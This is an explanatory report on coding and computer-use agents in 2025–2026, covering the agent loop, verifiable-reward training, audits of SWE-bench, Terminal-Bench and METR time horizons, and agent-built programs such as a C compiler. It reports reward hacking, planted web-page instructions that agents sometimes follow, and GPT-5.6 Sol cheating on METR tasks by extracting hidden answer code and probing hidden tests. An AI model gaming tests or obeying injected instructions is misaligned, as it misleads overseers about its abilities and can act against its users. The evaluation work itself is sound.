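# Coding agents and computer-use agents, 2025 to 2026: gains in capability, speed of deployment, and lessons for forecasting

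## How coding agents and computer-use agents work, and how their progress is counted

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to read, edit and run the code in a software project. A computer-use agent operates a desktop or web browser by viewing screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. In both, the model acts, reads the result and acts again in a loop until it stops. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of a computer-use agent called Operator in January 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the coding agent Claude Code a month later, and OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in the spring. In *2025*, a review of the year, the software developer Willison (2025) ranked the release of Claude Code as the most important event. Willison had avoided the word "agent" until September 2025 because everyone who used it seemed to mean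 something different. He then settled on "an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which is roughly what most people who build these systems now mean.

### From completing lines to running in a loop

Before agents, programmers mostly used language models for code completion. The editor sends the code around the cursor to a model, the model returns the next line or block, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. The editor doesn't run the suggestion or send the model feedback on whether it worked. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, distinguishes agents from completion tools by their larger tasks and greater autonomy. A developer can hand an agent a whole job, such as finding and fixing a bug.

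The loop is short. The program sends the model a description of the task and scans the reply for requests to use a tool. It carries out those requests, asking the user for permission before using a sensitive tool. Then it adds the reply and the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

Anthropic's documentation goes turn by turn through one small task, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. The model first requests a run of the project's tests. The software around the model, called the harness, runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation. The model then requests the login code and its tests, and the harness returns the contents of both files. Next the model requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The model then reports in plain text that the bug is fixed,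 and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool request.

In this example the first edit works. When an edit fails, the model can correct it without any extra mechanism, because the output of the failed run is already in the conversation and the model can use the error message to write the next edit. Once the edits are done, some agents save their changes as a commit (one saved set of changes to a project), and some then open a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the project.

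The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the task is done. A limit on the number of turns can also end it. With a limit of two, the run above would have stopped before the edit.

Each step makes the conversation longer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that Codex sends the entire conversation with each call to the model, so the data sent over a task grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds *k* tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), then *n* steps send about *kn*²/2 tokens. Reusing earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the conversation makes the computation needed to run the model grow linearly instead. The context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call, still limits the conversation's length. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so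 the harness replaces the conversation with a summary when it grows too long. Details get lost this way, and Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads with every request.

### The same loop on a desktop

Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* gives the example request "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop". The model receives a screenshot and replies with a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, to open a web browser, and a request for a new screenshot. Once the browser is open, one reply can tell the program to click near the top of the window, type "pictures of cats" and take another screenshot. Choosing and saving an image takes further rounds. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so the developer's program performs each click, captures the screen and returns the image. If one action in a reply fails, the program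 skips the rest because, for example, the typing depends on the click before it.

Computer-use agents get poorer feedback than coding agents. A failed test identifies the check that failed, but a computer-use agent must infer from a screenshot whether a click had the intended effect. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to inspect a new screenshot after every step. Dropdown menus and scrollbars can also cause trouble. Whatever appears on the screen enters the conversation, including instructions to the agent that a stranger has planted on a web page, and Claude follows these in some circumstances.

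### What the model does and what the harness does

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model reasons, the tools act, and the harness supplies the tools and manages the model's input. The harness lists the available tools in its message to the model. The model answers with structured text that names a tool and its inputs, and the harness reads that text, runs the tool and returns the output. So the model produces only text, even when the result is a changed file or a submitted form.

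The harness also enforces permissions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve file edits and shell commands. In automatic mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. When a user or a rule blocks a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Robbes and colleagues consider the model the biggest contributor to an agent's performance. That is plausible, but even the best model cannot use tests to correct its code if the harness has no tool for running them. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model may score differently in different harnesses.

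### Why code came first

Much of the models' improvement came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, attributes most of the capability progress of 2025 to it, because models stayed about the same size while this stage of training became much longer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model scores each answer according to what people tend to prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

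For code, the checking function can be a test suite. *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the quantity that training maximises, which in shorter notation is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The reward *r* is 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and 𝔼[*r*] is its average over the model's answers. *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. One widely used algorithm has the model attempt the same task several times and rates each attempt against the others. Whatever the successful attempts did then becomes more likely next time, without anyone having to write down how to fix the bug.

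In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that it is easier to train a model on a task when the answer is easier to check. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Code with thorough tests has most of these properties, and many software projects already have tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes.

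A memo that advises a client is hard to check. Two competent readers may disagree about its quality, and checking its facts may take longer than writing it did, as Wei notes of essays. It may take years to learn whether the advice was sound. Some office work is easier to check, since a spreadsheet can have right answers and it is easy to see whether a file is in the right folder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the builders of training tasks started with mathematics and code and have since moved into office routines such as navigating Salesforce, filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets.

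The people Epoch AI interviewed consistently raised the problem of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. This can also happen with code, since a test suite checks only what its writers thought to test, but the problem probably gets worse as the check gets vaguer. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), a research lead at Prime Intellect, discusses substitutes for a clean check, including written scoring guides and language models that act as judges. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) cautions that rule-based rewards do not scale to complex tasks, and that hand-made rewards and rewards from a model alone are both prone to gaming. How long code keeps its advantage therefore depends on how good the substitutes become.

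Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 on this kind of training for code, especially in combination with their own harnesses. He says the results showed in November 2025, when coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". This is one heavy user's judgement, and he offers no measurement for it.

### The forms in which people meet agents

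Products built on the loop differ mainly in where the work happens and how closely people supervise it. Cursor puts an agent inside a code editor, where the programmer can inspect its changes alongside the rest of the project. Claude Code started in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and works on files on the user's own machine. The cloud version of Codex takes a task description, works on it remotely and files a pull request when it finishes. Willison likes this arrangement because the agent can't damage the user's own computer, so it can safely run without asking for approval at every step.

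OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced Operator, which worked in a web browser and handed control back to the user for sensitive steps such as entering login details. The newest form is the always-on personal agent, and the usual example is OpenClaw. OpenClaw's first code appeared in November 2025. By February 2026, according to Willison, Mac Minis were starting to sell out around Silicon Valley because people wanted a small computer to run these agents.

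These categories overlap more each year. Anthropic now offers the same Claude Code loop in the terminal, in a desktop app, in editors and on the web, so a count of "Claude Code users" includes people who work in several different ways.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about agents' progress may concern what an agent can do in a test, who is allowed to use it, how many people use it, or what happens to its output. Any of these can change without the others, so a forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

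**Capability** is usually measured as the share of tasks an agent completes in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Some benchmarks count only tasks the agent finishes entirely (full completion). Others average the share of checkpoints it meets on each task (a partial score), which is never lower than full completion on the same tasks and is often much higher. The research organisation METR instead reports a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

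Averages like these don't show how much an agent's success rate can vary from task to task. When OpenAI launched Operator, it reported that its model had a 38.1% success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks on which people reached 72.4%. It also published small sets of repeated trials on single requests. The agent created a shopping list in a to-do app in 10 of 10 attempts, but completed a search for a particular kind of townhouse in 3 of 10. A search for a concert hall succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt included detailed hints about the website, and in 3 of 10 with fewer hints. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by chance alone.

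**Availability** is usually measured by launch date, which doesn't account for the conditions of the launch. A research preview is a limited early release, while general availability means the product is open to all customers. OpenAI released Operator on the day it was announced, but only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs about $200 a month. Sixteen months later, in May 2026, Anthropic still offered computer use from Claude Code's terminal only as a research preview on Macs, for Pro and Max subscribers but not Team or Enterprise customers. Launch dates also don't show how long a company had the system in-house beforehand.

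**Use** can be measured in several ways, and companies choose which measures to publish. Weekly active users are the accounts that used a product at least once in a week, by the company's own count. An account that asked one question counts the same as one that ran ten agents all week.

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Willison reports that Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at $1 billion as of 2 December 2025. If that figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, the month brought in about $83 million. A product whose monthly sales rose in a straight line from nothing to $83 million over a year would have earned only about $540 million in that year, so the run rate of a fast-growing product is well above its revenue for the past year. Run-rate revenue also depends on prices and on how heavily each customer uses the product, so it doesn't measure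 the number of users.

Researchers outside the companies can look for traces of agents in public code, such as a line naming an agent as co-author of a commit, or a file of instructions for an agent. Robbes and colleagues point out that users can switch off many of these traces. An instruction file shows that someone set up an agent, which is weaker evidence than a commit the agent wrote. Code completion inside an editor leaves no explicit trace, so researchers cannot use this method to compare agents with earlier tools.

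**Effect on output** is the hardest of the four to measure. Some researchers time developers on tasks with and without an agent, and others count commits, pull requests or releases. Experiments quickly become outdated. Robbes and colleagues cite one by Becker and colleagues in which developers using an early-2025 version of Cursor became 19% less productive while overestimating their gains, and note that the agent had limited abilities at the time. Counts of code include work whether or not anyone wanted it. For example, over the holidays at the end of 2025, Willison used coding agents to produce a JavaScript interpreter written in Python. It ran, and he published a playground where anyone could try it, but he conceded that nobody had needed one and described it as buggy, slow and insecure.

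## Tests of coding ability: SWE-bench and METR's time horizon

AI companies have mostly reported their models' coding ability as a score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. METR's time horizon converts results on a different set of tasks into an amount of human working time, which puts models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale. By mid-2026, neither could measure the best models reliably.

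### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that fixed it, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the problem.

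One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function made a database query even when the username was missing, and the human fix added two lines that make the function return early. The grader checks a model's answer with two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch a model that repairs the login function but breaks something else. SWE-bench counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

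When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model its creators tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some failures weren't the models' fault, because tests could accept only one particular solution and issue descriptions could leave out things that the tests checked. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the record on those 500 was 80.9%, up only six points from 74.9% six months earlier. Comparing this with 1.96% overstates the models' improvement somewhat, because OpenAI had filtered out many faulty tasks.

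Scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. Epoch AI describes its set-up in *SWE-bench Verified*. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. It cuts off the network and deletes the project's later history, where a model could look up the human fix. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness and raised its token limits, and the models it retested scored significantly higher.

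### What the audits found

As progress slowed, OpenAI examined the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model could fix the problem properly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three problems, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

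The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already near the practical ceiling. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

A model can pass a faulty task if it has seen the answer, and OpenAI found signs of this too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the human fix, including the line numbers. All three models could reproduce the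 fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. This is good evidence that their training data included parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI competes on the benchmark it was judging, though it also reported the problem in its own model. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced that benchmark in September, with harder and more varied tasks and code that models had not yet seen. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Codex agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or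 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

Some of the broken tasks had the same kinds of faults as those in Verified. Others had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, which inflates scores. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a score of 80.3% must include some passes on broken ones. Loose tests and copying may each explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A separate audit by one person, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15%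 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project's code, review pull requests before merging them and require more than passing tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents, without telling them which ones came from AI. METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers evidently differ over what is good enough, so METR expressed every result as a share of that 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, the model scores 50%.

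After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the issue. The kind of failure changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many solutions that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

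The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the evidence for this difference is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

The study probably understates what agents could achieve with some help. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study doesn't cover the models of 2026. It does help explain why Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown with early-2025 tools, even though the best models of that time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

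### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench (2025), first released in May 2025, tests how well agents carry out complex tasks in a terminal. Its developers replace the tasks to deal with faults and rising scores. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions up to August 2026, and the official instructions for running the benchmark now name version 4.1. The scores below come from Snorkel AI's and Terminal-Bench's tables.

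| Version | Released | Tasks | Selected scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | GPT-6 Astra 87.4%, GPT-5.5 83.4%, Claude Fable 5 83.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 78.9% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 33.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 21.1% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | GPT-6 Luna 16.4% (19th place), Claude Sonnet 5 12.4% |

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 87.4%. A score that high leaves little room to distinguish the model from a better one, and at least one agent can already solve each task. Terminal-Bench 3.0 restored that room with a new set of tasks, which lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 83.1% to 33.8%.

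Repairing a benchmark can also change scores. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some had relied on outside software that later changed, some had allowed too little time or computing power for a valid solution, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% better on the repaired set. The choice of harness can also change a score by several points. In the official table for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness.

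Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks and dropped the tasks that had become too easy. The benchmark now numbers its versions so that users know which results are still valid. When the first number changes, users must run their agents again, and a chart that joins scores from before and after the change is meaningless. When only the second number changes, they just need to regrade the old runs.

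### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage score on any of these benchmarks depends on how hard the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon as a unit for comparing results across different sets of tasks.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. METR then has the AI model being tested attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

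Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes this decline with a logistic curve. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *p*(*t*) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human a time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Solving for the task length at any other success rate *p* gives

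$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, on the older of its two task suites, the 80% horizon was 27 minutes and the 50% horizon was 289 minutes, which is 3.42 doublings longer. Over that range, the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), fall from ln 4, or about 1.39, to 0. The slope is therefore 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling of task length.

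These two numbers determine the curve's success rate for a task of any length. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, and 0.41 times 2.27 is 0.93, which corresponds to a success rate of about 72%. For an eight-hour task, the rate is about 43%. So an eightfold increase in length lowers the success rate by less than 30 percentage points, and a model with a 50% horizon of almost five hours fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

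For a success rate of 99%, the same formula gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't match the model's actual success rate when that rate is very high. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, whereas the entire older suite had 170. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could reach 99% and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

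Even at lower success rates, the slope depends partly on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures a probability near zero, so the fitted curve becomes flatter to account for them. To show the effect, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improves the model's results, it lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

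### What the number means

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the rate can vary widely between those tasks. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

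The people in the comparison are new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already works on the code would probably be quicker. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Horizons can be very different in other fields. For visual computer use, they were 40 to 100 times shorter.

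In its merge study, METR applied the same kind of curve to SWE-bench and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths. Still, the gap is large enough that a horizon based on automated tests is a poor guide to how much work an agent can finish to a maintainer's satisfaction.

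### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current suite in January 2026, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. The table uses results from this suite.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
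| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added to METR's page in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last value comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before*. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. METR's software had been penalising steep curves, which is a standard precaution in statistics but didn't belong in this calculation. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's value fell by about 17% from the 14.5 hours that akimakimov (2026) recorded at the time in *AGI Progress Journal*.

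Each value also has a wide margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. On the older suite it ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and one of the method's main authors reported having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes as on trend, but the interval, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, would fit several different trends. The comparison across years is safer, because even a twofold error at each end is small compared with the roughly 200-fold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

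### Why the doubling times differ

METR has published several doubling times for the 50% horizon. The doubling time is 196 days (about seven months) over all models since 2019, 131 days (a little over four months) from 2023 onwards, and 89 days from 2024 onwards. In a year, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate, about 7-fold at the 131-day rate, and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

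Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. If progress accelerated around 2024, a line through all the data since 2019 averages a slower period with a faster one. A line through only recent models describes the current pace better, but it is based on so few models that one or two unusual measurements can change its slope.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend line between them became steeper although the models had not changed. METR attributes this to adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. METR published the 89-day figure before the March correction, which lowered the newest values most, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

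Using the corrected value for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in the 1,059 days between GPT-4 and that model, or once every 138 days. That is close to the figure of about four months, although it depends on just two models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. On that view, the fast doubling times come from a one-off expansion in this kind of training, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate them for several years.

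### Too few long tasks

The current suite has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and the other lengths are estimates. On shorter tasks with measured times, about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR says that none exceeds 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated.

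With so few tasks, a handful can change the result. Most of the suite is private, but METR has published a small part of it, including five research-engineering tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Without the public tasks, the model's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects the influence of a few tasks. Noise in the task lengths may also inflate the horizon, since METR has probably overestimated the length of some of the tasks with the longest recorded times. A rough adjustment for this would cut the Opus 4.6 value by another 25% to 40%.

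The shortage also affected earlier results. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, argues that progress in 2025 was largely in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks on publicly known topics. A company could raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, possibly without meaning to. One commenter accepts that the data are noisy and open to gaming, but finds it hard to attack the conclusion that horizons have grown exponentially. That seems right for the long trend, which covers several orders of magnitude, but the criticism is stronger against claims about a few months of progress. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

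In June 2026 METR ran into a further problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating in this model's attempts than in those of any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

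| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR considers none of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, this model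 can't serve as an independent check on the trend.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a newer estimate from a different test, which measures what the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The estimated 50% horizon is roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This isn't comparable with METR's values, which come from agents that reason and use tools over many steps. The test's creators had previously expected horizons of this kind to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra is already close to the top of their suite, too.

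## Three large programs written by agents: a C compiler, a browser and the port of Bun

METR's tasks are too short to show whether agents can write a program that would take a team months. In the first half of 2026, three engineers tried this directly. Carlini had agents write a compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser that agents wrote at Cursor. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) covers moving Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

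Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and Lin works for Cursor. Each used agents that his employer sells. All three made the code public, but they reported the figures below themselves.

| | C compiler | Browser | Port of Bun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Varied by role, GPT-5.2 preferred | Mostly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | About 64 at peak |
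| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week | 11 days |
| Output tokens | 140 million | Not reported separately | 690 million |
| Cost at API prices | Just under $20,000 | Not reported | About $165,000 |
| Lines of code | About 100,000 | More than 1 million | 1,009,272 added |
| Human part | One researcher, mostly building tests | Designing roles and prompts | One engineer, supervising about 50 workflows |
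| Main check | Test suites and an existing compiler | An agent acting as judge | Bun's own tests and reviewing agents |

### The C compiler

Carlini's harness was a short script that started a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ended. Sixteen copies of it ran at once, each with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git rejected the later claim and that agent had to pick another. No agent was in charge. Each took whatever problem looked most obvious, merged its work with everyone else's and deleted its claim. The next session had no memory of this work, but it could read notes that earlier agents had left in the project.

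This worked well while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. When the pass rate reached 99%, the agents moved on to compiling small open-source programs, one each. They got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

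Carlini got the agents making progress again with a new test that used GCC, an established open-source compiler. The test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

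Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. They also had to print very little, to save space in the context window. Claude couldn't track time and would spend hours running the full test suite, so he added a fast option that ran a sample of 1% or 10%. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on each commit.

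The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passes about 99% of most compiler test suites. It still calls GCC for the 16-bit code needed to start Linux on an x86 processor, because that code must fit within 32 kilobytes and Claude's version came to more than 60. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Programs built with Claude's compiler are also less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits. Even so, this was a quick advance on Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about three months earlier and could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't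 compile any large real project.

Carlini calls this a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term is generous, since the model had very probably seen the source code of existing compilers in its training data. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner described it as a "competent textbook implementation".

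### The browser

Cursor also started with agents of equal rank that claimed tasks for themselves, but this failed. Agents held their locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. The method may have worked better for Carlini because his agents each made a separate file for a single task, whereas Cursor's had to take turns updating one shared file.

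Lin's team then let agents read the shared file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish. Carlini had an advantage here too, because failing tests gave his agents a ready-made list of things to fix.

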